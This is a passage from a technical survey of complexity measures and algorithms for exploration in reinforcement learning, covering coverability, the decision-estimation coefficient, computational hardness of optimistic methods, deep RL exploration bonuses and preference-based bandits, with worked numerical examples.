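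As before, a wrong candidate's errors cancel on data from any other candidate's policy, so the Bellman rank is 1,024. The Bellman eluder dimension over the policy family is also 1,024 at any tolerance below 0.1. The V-type version no longer helps, because the errors occur in the rooms, where the robot has no choice to make. OLIVE, which tests average errors, eliminates one candidate per round and may need 1,024 rounds.

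Because squared errors do not cancel, every wrong candidate has an average squared error of 0.01 on every policy's data, and each episode adds evidence against all of them. With β = 10, GOLF discards them all after about 1,000 episodes. The coverability is 2, because there are 2,048 combinations of picture and room and no policy reaches any one of them with probability above 1/1,024.

In this example the point family still gives a Bellman eluder dimension of 1, because each error has the same size at every point. But if F also contains many functions that are each wrong about a different picture that never occurs, both families give a large dimension, while C stays at 2.

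Xie and colleagues prove that for every m there is a two-step problem with two actions and a complete class of m functions in which C is constant but the Bellman eluder dimension over the policy family is of order m. On these problems, GOLF's regret is of order √(T log m), up to other logarithmic factors, whereas OLIVE needs on the order of m episodes.

Coverability, in turn, does not capture generalisation between actions. Consider a bandit with 1,000 arms whose rewards are linear in five features. For each arm there is a policy that always plays it, so C is 1,000, but the eluder dimension is only of order 5 log(1/ε).

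Coverability also seems hard to weaken. Xie and colleagues tried requiring μ to cover only the Bellman errors of functions in F, which is enough for offline learning but not for online learning. Even with a complete class and two actions, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially in the smaller of H and the coverage constant, up to the number of states. It is unclear whether completeness is necessary, since the proof depends on squared errors and nobody had shown that realisability is enough.

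The learner also needs value functions to exploit coverability. Li studies learners that have only a set of policies, which may not include an optimal one. On some problems with constant coverability, any such learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a simulator that lets it return to states it has already visited.

### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

Xie and colleagues show that putting squared errors on past data into the definition of the Bellman eluder dimension does not fully repair it. The modified dimension can be of order C/ε, which leads to a regret bound of order T^(2/3). They also describe two families of problems for which the modified dimension is equally large. In one family every algorithm has regret of order at least T^(2/3), while in the other GOLF achieves √T. The dimension cannot distinguish them because it counts how often an error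 exceeds ε, but not by how much.

Their sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) takes the size of the error into account. It is the largest value, over all sequences of T distributions dₜ and Bellman errors φₜ at one step, of

Σₜ ( E_dₜ[φₜ] )² / max( 1, Σ E_dᵢ[φₜ²] ), where the inner sum runs over i before t.

The numerator is the error on new data, and the denominator is the evidence against the same function in old data. GOLF keeps every denominator below about β, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its regret by order H√(SEC · βT). The SEC is at most of order C log T, and also at most of order (ε²T + d) log T for every ε, where d is the Bellman eluder dimension at tolerance ε. A bound on either measure therefore also bounds the SEC. In the example with 1,024 pictures, the SEC is about 10 for a million episodes.

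### Bilinear classes and witness rank

Other measures keep the structure of Bellman rank but change the quantity the learner tests. A linear mixture model, for example, combines d known models using an unknown weight vector θ⋆. The average Bellman error of candidate g on data from candidate f's policy is the inner product of θ_g − θ⋆, where θ_g is g's weight vector, with a vector that depends on both f's policy and g's value function. Because that second vector depends on g, the rank of the error matrix can exceed d. If the learner instead tests how well g's model predicts the average of f's value function at the next state, the second vector depends only on f and the rank is at most d.

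Du and colleagues generalised this to bilinear classes in 2021. A problem belongs to a bilinear class if it has a loss with two properties. First, the average loss of g on f's data must equal the inner product of W(g) − W(f⋆) with X(f), for some vector-valued functions W and X. Second, f's own average Bellman error must be at most the absolute value of that inner product when g = f. The loss may depend on f, as it does in the mixture model. The elliptical potential lemma then limits how many times the optimistic candidate can be wrong. The algorithm, BiLin-UCB, needs realisability but not completeness.

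Witness rank, from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues, applies to classes of models. The learner uses a set of test functions to compare a candidate model's predictions with real transitions, and picks the function that shows the largest discrepancy, called the witness. The witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank and can be exponentially smaller. Suppose a state consists of 20 bits, and each new bit depends on two old bits and on which of two actions the learner takes. There are more than a million states, but only 160 probabilities describe the transitions at each step, and the witness rank is bounded in terms of that number. Sun and colleagues proved that a general family of value-based algorithms, including OLIVE, can need exponentially many episodes in such problems.

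Bilinear rank also averages signed errors. Xie and colleagues found that it therefore misses problems with low coverability, as Bellman rank does.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

The measures above all assume that the learner acts optimistically. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the class itself determine how to explore. In a bandit, let f̂ be the learner's current estimate, let p be a probability distribution over actions, and let a_f be the best action under f. The coefficient is

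dec_γ(F, f̂) = min over p, max over f in F, of E[ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ( f(a) − f̂(a) )² ], where a is drawn from p.

The first part is the regret if f is true. The second part is the information the action gives about whether f or f̂ is right, and γ converts that information into units of reward. The coefficient of the class, dec_γ(F), is the largest value over all estimates that are averages of functions in F.

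The algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions or E2D, repeats three steps.

1. It forms f̂ by averaging all candidates, with weights that fall exponentially in their past squared errors.
2. It computes the distribution p that attains the minimum in the coefficient.
3. It draws an action from p and records the reward.

E2D never eliminates a candidate. One that is far from f̂ on the actions p chooses has a large penalty, so it has no influence on the maximum. The regret bound follows directly from the definition. Since f⋆ is in F, the expected regret in a round is at most dec_γ(F) plus γ times the squared error of f̂ at the chosen action. Summing gives

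Reg(T) ≤ dec_γ(F) · T + γ · Est,

where Est is the total squared error of the estimates, which is of order log(N/δ) for N functions.

For A unrelated arms, the best distribution gives arm a probability 1/(λ + 4γ · gap(a)), where gap(a) is how far a's estimate is below the highest one and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If three arms have estimates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are about 75%, 19% and 6% for γ = 10, and about 97%, 2.4% and 0.6% for γ = 100. The coefficient is (A − 1)/(4γ), so the best choice of γ gives regret of order √(AT log N).

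For the class with ten binary tests, E2D can play a random test with a small probability q and otherwise play the best arm under f̂. If f has the same best arm as f̂, the regret is at most 2q. If their best arms differ, at least one test distinguishes f from f̂, and the penalty is at least γq/10. Setting q = 20/γ makes the penalty at least 2, which cancels the largest possible regret. The coefficient is therefore at most 40/γ, and the regret rate depends on the number of tests instead of the number of arms. Foster and Rakhlin mention a refinement of E2D that also removes the growth with T.

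A small eluder dimension implies a small coefficient, up to logarithms. If the maximum runs only over the confidence set and γ = 0, playing the optimistic action guarantees a value of at most the width at that action. The earlier width analysis is therefore one way to bound the coefficient, though the revealing tests show that it is not always the best.

### The remaining gap between upper and lower bounds

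The same definition works for MDPs and other problems with observations. Here the candidates are models, and the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data, replaces the squared difference in reward. Est is then of order log(N/δ) for N models.

The lower bound uses a constrained form of the coefficient, which replaces the penalty with a restriction to models whose root-mean-square Hellinger distance from the reference model is at most ε under p. After T rounds, a learner cannot reliably detect distances of about 1/√T, so every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least T times the constrained coefficient at ε = 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound has the same form with ε = √(log(N/δ)/T), plus a term of order √(T log(N/δ)).

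For A unrelated arms, the two bounds are of order √(AT) and √(AT log N), which differ by a factor of 3.7 for a million functions. The gap is much wider when a model has many parameters. In a tabular MDP with S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20, E2D's guarantee is of order H²S^(3/2)A√T, or 4 million times √T, whereas the best rate is √(HSAT), or 141 times √T. Most of the difference comes from estimating the whole model.

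The penalty form can also be loose by itself. Foster and Rakhlin analyse a problem with a test that earns no reward and identifies the good arm only with probability q. With a million rounds, q = 0.001 and 10¹² arms, a learner can repeat the test until it identifies the good arm, with regret of about 1,000. The constrained form gives this √T rate up to logarithms, while the penalty form gives at least order T^(3/4), or about 32,000, for every choice of γ. Foster and Rakhlin still prefer the penalty form for designing algorithms because it is simpler and usually gives the same rate.

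### Model-free versions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate only Q-functions, and there may be far fewer Q-functions than models. In 2023, Foster and colleagues proposed an optimistic version of the decision-estimation coefficient, whose estimation error depends on the number of Q-functions. The resulting regret rates were worse than GOLF's, and the method needed optimism to drive exploration.

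Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, remove the optimism. Their method groups together all models that have the same optimal Q-function and tracks only which group is right. The new coefficient, Dig-DEC, is never larger than the optimistic one, and they construct problems where it is arbitrarily smaller. (The bound is model-free only in the sense that the number of models does not appear in it. The learner may still use the model class in its computations.)

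They also improve the estimation step. For complete classes with a small Bellman eluder dimension or coverability, regret falls from order T^(2/3) to √T, the first time this approach has matched GOLF's rate. For bilinear classes, where the learner estimates average errors, it falls from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) if the data come from the policies being tested, and from T^(5/6) to T^(7/9) otherwise. After a million episodes, T^(7/9) is about 46,000 and √T is 1,000, so this method's regret rate is still much worse when it estimates average errors.

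Without optimism, the method can handle rewards that an adversary changes every episode while the transitions stay fixed. Assuming that rewards are linear in known features, Liu and colleagues obtain the first model-free regret bounds for general transition structures when the learner sees only the rewards on its own path.

### Bounds without the eluder dimension

In contextual bandits with few actions, the regret bound need not depend on the eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin's 2020 algorithm, a special case of E2D applied separately to each context, has regret of order √(AT log N). In the earlier example with 1,000 types of patient, where the optimistic learner lost 500 units, this bound is about 117 units, ignoring constants. The algorithm works because it gives each patient the apparently worse treatment with a small probability, without first having to believe in an unlikely benefit.

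Safety constraints make such randomisation harder. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) studies a learner that has an unknown cost function and one action known to be safe, and whose expected cost must not exceed a limit in any round. If the safe action costs 0.1, the limit is 0.3 and another action might cost as much as 0.9, the learner can play the uncertain action with probability at most 0.25. Earlier work by Pacchiano and colleagues had regret of order √(dT) + d, where d combines the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes.

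The new algorithm keeps a confidence set for costs only. For rewards, it adds a bonus to actions that its past policies would rarely have chosen for the current context. With a finite number of actions, regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability the expected cost stays within the limit in every round.

The improvement is larger for rewards than for costs. The reward class only needs a small covering number, but the cost class must also contain every mixture of its members, and Hu and colleagues prove that this condition already keeps the eluder dimension polylogarithmic. They also give a counterexample showing that a small covering number alone is not enough for costs.

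### Comparison of the measures

In the last column, a matching lower bound is one that holds for every class, so a large value of the measure proves that the problem is hard.

| Measure | Applied to | Main assumptions | Algorithm | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension | Reward functions or models | Realisability | Optimism, Thompson sampling | No; revealing actions are a counterexample |
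| Bellman rank | Average Bellman errors | Realisability, few actions | OLIVE | No; only for worst-case problems of a given rank, with a gap |
| Bellman eluder dimension | Bellman errors and distributions | Realisability, completeness | GOLF | No; low coverability is a counterexample |
| Bilinear rank | Average of a chosen loss | Realisability, a suitable loss | BiLin-UCB | No |
| Witness rank | Transition models | Realisable models, test functions | Model-based elimination | No |
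| Coverability | State-action distributions of policies | Completeness | GOLF | No; optimal rate for contextual bandits |
| Sequential extrapolation coefficient | Bellman errors and distributions | Completeness | GOLF | None known |
| Decision-estimation coefficient | The whole class of models | Realisability | E2D | Yes, up to the cost of estimation |

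## Computation and use in practice

The bounds so far cover the number of episodes a learner needs, but not the computation between episodes. OLIVE, for example, tests every candidate function separately, so its running time grows with the number of functions N, while the number of episodes it needs grows with log N. A linear class with 10 parameters and 20 possible values for each contains about 10 trillion functions, but log N is only about 30. Jiang and colleagues call this running time OLIVE's biggest drawback and did not test the algorithm empirically because of it.

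### Why the optimistic step is hard

A faster implementation would have to search the class without listing its members. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) asked in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* whether three standard optimisation routines could do this: finding the policy with the lowest average cost on a dataset, linear programming over value functions, and least-squares regression.

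Before each batch, OLIVE has to find the value function and policy with the highest predicted starting value among those whose average Bellman error is near zero on every earlier batch. Dann and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even in tabular MDPs where the learner knows every average exactly. The three routines run in polynomial time on tabular problems, so a polynomial number of calls to them cannot solve OLIVE's problem unless P = NP.

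For a fixed policy, OLIVE's constraints are linear in the value function and the problem is a linear program. Choosing the policy and value function together is hard because each constraint sums errors over many states. An error in one state can cancel an error in another, so the learner can't choose its actions state by state. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies to consider. This difficulty comes from OLIVE rather than from tabular learning itself, since UCB-VI needs only one backward pass per episode.

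GOLF maximises over a set defined by squared errors, and this set need not be convex. Suppose action A gives no reward and leads to a state with two actions, B and C, and every candidate values B at 0.5. One candidate values A at 0.5 and C at 0, and another values both at 1. Both candidates have zero Bellman error. Their average values A at 0.75 and C at 0.5, so its target for A is 0.5 and its squared error grows by 0.0625 at every visit. With β = 10, the average leaves the confidence set after about 160 visits, while both original candidates stay. Standard methods for convex problems therefore do not apply, and there is no efficient solver in general. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the optimisation problems in algorithms of this kind as intractable even for linear classes that satisfy completeness.

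### Special cases with fast algorithms

The table lists conditions that are sufficient for a fast algorithm.

| Problem | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tabular MDP | None |
| Linear MDP | None |
| Linear Q-functions, complete class | Deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions, or policies that can explore every feature direction |
| Q-function of every policy is linear | A simulator, or deterministic transitions |
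| Few hidden states, rich observations | Deterministic transitions between hidden states, and fast optimisation routines |

The last row is VALOR, an algorithm by Dann and colleagues. Because transitions are deterministic, a sequence of actions always leads to the same hidden state. At each new sequence, VALOR computes the highest and lowest values that any remaining value function assigns to the state reached. If the two are nearly equal, the learner already has an accurate estimate of the value and does not explore beyond that state. Otherwise it continues from there. Both computations are linear programs, and the learner chooses its policy in a separate step, which avoids the joint problem that makes OLIVE hard to compute.

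VALOR's guarantee requires far more episodes in return. With M hidden states, its bound is of order M³H⁸A/ε⁵, up to logarithmic factors. For M = H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is of order 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes, compared with 4 × 10⁷ for OLIVE.

### Freezing the policy

The algorithm of Ke and colleagues covers the deterministic case in the fourth row. They assume that the Q-function of every policy, not only the optimal one, is linear in d known features. Adding features can break completeness but not this assumption.

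A natural method estimates the current policy's Q-function from observed returns and then improves the policy, but the returns become out of date as soon as the policy changes. Earlier algorithms collected new returns by restarting a simulator from the same states, which an online learner cannot do.

Frozen Policy Iteration stores only returns that will stay valid. For each step, it keeps a matrix Σ built from the stored feature vectors, like Vₜ in a linear bandit, and treats an action with feature vector x as covered if xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ ε². The learner follows three rules.

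1. In a state where every action is covered, it takes the action with the highest estimated value and never changes that choice.
2. In any other state, it takes an uncovered action.
3. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. It stores that state and action with the total reward from there to the end, and discards the rest of the episode.

Every state after the stored one was fully covered, so the learner's choices there no longer change. Transitions are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead along the same path, and the stored total remains a valid sample for all later policies. With random transitions, the same action could later lead to a state where the policy is still changing.

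Each stored pair adds more than ε² to the sum in the elliptical potential lemma. The learner can therefore store only about d/ε² pairs per step, up to logarithmic factors, and it acts greedily throughout all but about dH/ε² episodes.

When the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, the regret is of order dH²√T, up to logarithms. For H = 1, this is the optimal rate for linear bandits. For d = H = 10, the bound improves on the trivial one only after a million episodes. Ke and colleagues also extend the method to classes with a bounded eluder dimension. They point out that many simulated control benchmarks are random mainly in their starting state, so assuming deterministic transitions is less restrictive there than it may seem.

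### A penalty instead of a constraint

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, remove the confidence set altogether. In each episode, their learner MEX picks the function f that maximises

max over a of f₁(s₁, a) − η Σₕ Lₕ(f), summed over steps h = 1, …, H.

Here Lₕ(f) is GOLF's excess squared error and η is a weight fixed in advance. A candidate that fits badly can still be chosen, but only if it predicts a higher value.

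In the three-round example with two arms, W predicted 0.9 and had a squared error of 0.281 after round 1, while X predicted 0.8 and had an error of 0.001. With η = 1, their scores are 0.62 and 0.80, so the learner switches to X, as it did with the confidence set. With η = 0.3, W still scores 0.82, so the learner plays W's arm again. A larger η makes the learner abandon poorly fitting hypotheses sooner, but as η grows to infinity, the learner follows the best-fitting hypothesis and stops exploring.

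The regret proof replaces guaranteed optimism with a comparison. Let fₜ be the function chosen in episode t and Eₜ the total of its expected squared Bellman errors on past data. Q⋆ was also available, so fₜ can predict less than the optimal value only if it fits better than Q⋆. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most η(β − Eₜ). The other part of the regret is the amount by which fₜ overestimates its own policy. For any μ > 0, the sum of these overestimates is at most

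(μ/2) Σ Eₜ + d/(2μ), plus lower-order terms.

Here d is the generalised eluder coefficient, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is small for bilinear classes and for problems with a low Bellman eluder dimension or witness rank. Choosing μ = 2η cancels the Eₜ terms and leaves ηβT + d/(4η). With η = √(d/(βT)), this is of order √(dβT), the same order as with a confidence set.

The learner needs to know d and T to set η this way. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact maximum, which is still hard with a neural network. Evaluating the objective for even one candidate requires a regression, because the excess squared error contains an infimum over a second function.

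#### Tests in simulated robots

Liu and colleagues added the penalty idea to two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3, which learns values directly, and MBPO, which also learns a model of the environment. The theorem does not cover the TD3 version, which drops the infimum and so uses the ordinary squared error between a prediction and its target as its loss. This version also raises the values of the policy's actions relative to random actions across all stored states, instead of raising the predicted value at the starting state.

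The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds per result. In the sparse-reward tasks, a simulated robot received a reward only when it reached a target speed or position. For the TD3 comparison, the target speed was 3 for the hopper, walker and cheetah robots, and a four-legged robot had to reach the point (2, 0). For the MBPO comparison, the target speed was 1 for the walker and 1.5 for the others. The TD3 version weighted optimism at 0.001 in the sparse tasks and 0.0005 in the standard ones.

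TD3 failed in many of the sparse tasks, and its modified version did much better. The modified version also learned faster and reached higher returns in the standard tasks. The modified version of MBPO reached the target speeds more reliably than MBPO. The MBPO comparison better isolates the effect of optimism, because the two algorithms differ only in the term that makes the learned model optimistic. Neither baseline explores by tracking uncertainty, so the robot tests show that optimism helps but not that a penalty is better than other ways of producing it.

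### Bonuses and ensembles

Algorithms such as F-LSVI and MQL-UCB need a bonus that reflects the width of the confidence set at each state and action. A d × d matrix gives this width directly in a linear class, but computing it in a general class requires a search over pairs of functions. Li and Zhang assume that the learner has a bonus oracle, a computable function that lies between the squared uncertainty D² and C·D² for some constant C, so the bonus is too large by a factor of at most √C. The proof still holds under this assumption, but the oracle must do the hard computation.

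Deep reinforcement learning uses rougher substitutes for confidence sets. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) give the learner a bonus for expected information gain about the environment. They prove that the bonus vanishes once the learner is sufficiently certain, and approximate it with Gaussian processes or ensembles of neural networks.

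An ensemble trains several networks on the same problem and treats their disagreement as the width. The learner can instead imitate Thompson sampling by following one randomly chosen member for an episode. A small ensemble is unlikely to contain the most optimistic plausible functions. Even if ten members were independent draws from the exact posterior, the highest prediction among them would fall in the top 1% of the posterior only about one time in ten. Liu and colleagues note that ensembles take a lot of computation and have no guarantee beyond tabular and linear problems.

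#### Random functions with known values

Most deep reinforcement learning still explores by taking occasional random actions, although many other exploration methods exist. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that these methods are awkward to add to existing algorithms. Many of them also give a bonus only after the learner has visited a state, so they do not encourage a first visit.

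VBE measures how well the learner can predict values it could in principle know exactly. It draws a random network g and gives each transition an artificial reward of g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the learned policy takes in s′. The discounted sum of these rewards along a path telescopes, so their true value function is g. The learner trains a second network to predict g from the artificial rewards. This network's error is large where data are scarce, and the bonus is the largest error over several such pairs of networks.

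VBE updates one predictor per step, so it needs about twice as much computation as Double DQN, the algorithm it extends. In classic exploration problems, it outperformed the ensemble method Bootstrap DQN and the reward-bonus methods RND and ACB. Wahab and colleagues avoid calling their bonus a confidence bound because they cannot show that it is valid. The bonus measures how hard a random function is to learn, which may differ from how uncertain the real Q-function is.

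#### Where neural uncertainty fails

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied why uncertainty-based methods perform inconsistently. Each of their networks is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed random part. Training cancels the random part wherever there are data, and the networks should continue to disagree elsewhere.

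In a regression test with clustered data, this disagreement nearly vanished in the gaps between clusters, both for a ten-member ensemble and for networks whose random part was an ordinary ReLU network. In confidence-set terms, the width was close to zero at inputs the learner had never tried, so optimism would not lead it there. Building the random part from cosine waves instead made the disagreement grow with distance from the data.

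Another problem arises when the networks learn Q-functions. The random part enters the target for the previous step and acts like noise in the reward, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues train the value and uncertainty estimates separately. When they estimated the value of a partly trained policy for swinging a pole upright on a cart, separate training made the uncertainty match the actual errors more closely.

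The networks also have to keep adapting, because the areas of high uncertainty change as the learner explores. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of neurons became inactive and exploration stalled. Regularly moving the weights partway towards new random values prevented this.

DEVOTE, the algorithm that combines these fixes, found new states more effectively than strong exploration baselines and earned higher returns in continuous control. It sums the magnitudes of the uncertainties along a path, as F-LSVI does with its bonuses. Keeping their signs would preserve a full distribution over Q-functions, but this led to worse exploration in the experiments.

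### The eluder dimension as an interpretation

Some practical work cites the theory without computing any of its quantities. In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that rescales a network's weights after each training step, which limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input. They suggest that this lowers the eluder dimension of the function class and so reduces the exploration needed. They call the connection "a conceptual interpretation rather than a formal sample-complexity guarantee".

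That caution is justified, because a limit on the rate of change does not guarantee a useful regret bound. The functions on the cube [0, 1]ᵏ in the earlier grid example satisfy such a limit, yet for a robot with 30 inputs the lower bound on their eluder dimension exceeds 10³¹.

The experiments covered 67 tasks in eight families of benchmarks. Rescaling the weights helped when the stored data covered few situations, but it made values harder to fit when thousands of parallel simulations supplied broad data. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale the weights in small-scale training but not in parallel training. They also give recent data more weight in both settings and use one value network instead of two in the parallel setting.

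The modified versions of FlashSAC improved on the original's average area under the learning curve by 4.5% across nine small-scale environments and by 23.1% across fourteen parallel ones. The success rate on a task in which a humanoid robot carries a box rose from 19.8% to 96.4%. These gains come from all the changes together, so they are not a test of the eluder dimension, but they fit the general idea that constraining the function class matters less once the data cover most situations.

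### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one. In the model of *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, the learner picks two arms in each round and observes which one a person prefers. The person prefers x to x′ with probability σ(f⋆(x) − f⋆(x′)), where f⋆(x) is the reward of arm x and σ is the sigmoid. The regret in a round is the gap between the best arm's reward and the average reward of the two chosen arms.

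The algorithm, GINOP, builds a confidence set from the log-likelihood of the observed preferences. Let f̂ be the best fit, and let ω(x, x′) be the largest disagreement within the set about the difference f(x) − f(x′). GINOP plays the pair that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

Suppose three arms have estimates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the widths are 0.2 for the pair of arms 1 and 2, 0.9 for arms 1 and 3, and 0.7 for arms 2 and 3. Arms 1 and 3 have the highest score, 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.6, so the learner compares them even though arm 3 has the lowest estimate. As the widths shrink, the learner eventually plays arm 1 against itself, which scores 1.2 and causes no regret if arm 1 is the best.

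Regret is again at most a width. Write x and x′ for the chosen pair and x⋆ for the best arm. Since f⋆ and f̂ are both in the set,

f⋆(x⋆) − f⋆(x) ≤ f̂(x⋆) − f̂(x) + ω(x⋆, x) ≤ f̂(x′) − f̂(x) + ω(x, x′).

The second inequality holds because the learner chose the pair (x, x′) over (x⋆, x). Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound with the estimates reversed. Averaging the two bounds cancels the estimates, so the round's regret is at most ω(x, x′). An eluder-type count then bounds the sum of these widths.

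Under the sigmoid, the preference is almost certain when one arm is much better than the other, so observing it gives little information about the size of the difference. Earlier bounds for linear rewards were of order κd√T, where κ is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope. The paper's locally sensitive eluder dimension takes the slope at each comparison into account. The leading term of the regret then depends on the slope only where the best arm is compared with itself, and there the slope is 1/4. For this term, preferences are as informative as direct rewards. But κ still multiplies a lower-order term, so the guarantee may become useful only over a long run.

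There is some disagreement about how to remove κ. The paper argues that the localised eluder dimension of Bakhtiari and colleagues leaves an extra term proportional to T for generalised linear models, whereas they derive a term for the logistic model that hardly grows with T.

Feng and Fu study learning from preferences with many steps per episode, using a Thompson sampling algorithm with regret of order √T. Each candidate Q-function implies a reward for a trajectory, which is the sum over steps of its prediction at that step minus its average prediction for the next step. The learner can therefore compute the posterior from the likelihood of the observed preferences. Feng and Fu consider sampling more tractable than maximising over a confidence set, but sampling exactly from a posterior over a general class is also difficult. They also need completeness for an enlarged class that contains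 every possible posterior.

### Distance from language-model training

Preference learning is a standard part of training language models. According to Feng and Fu, developers typically train a reward model on comparisons collected in advance and then optimise a policy against that model. In the theory, the learner instead chooses what to compare in every round, based on its remaining uncertainty. Feng and Fu suggest that practitioners could also pair a new policy with an older one, as their learner does, instead of drawing both outputs from the same policy.

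The assumption that the transitions are known suits language models unusually well. When a model writes text, the state is the text so far and each action appends a token (a word or part of a word), so the state and action fully determine the next state.

The other conditions are much further from practice. Feng and Fu's regret bound grows with κ, which is about 10²¹⁷ for two 500-token responses if each token can earn a reward of up to 1. Capping the total reward would shrink κ, but with a cap of 1 the model could never predict more than a 73% chance that one response is preferred to another. Even a single ReLU unit can have an enormous eluder dimension, so bounds based on this dimension give no useful estimate of how many comparisons a language model's training needs.
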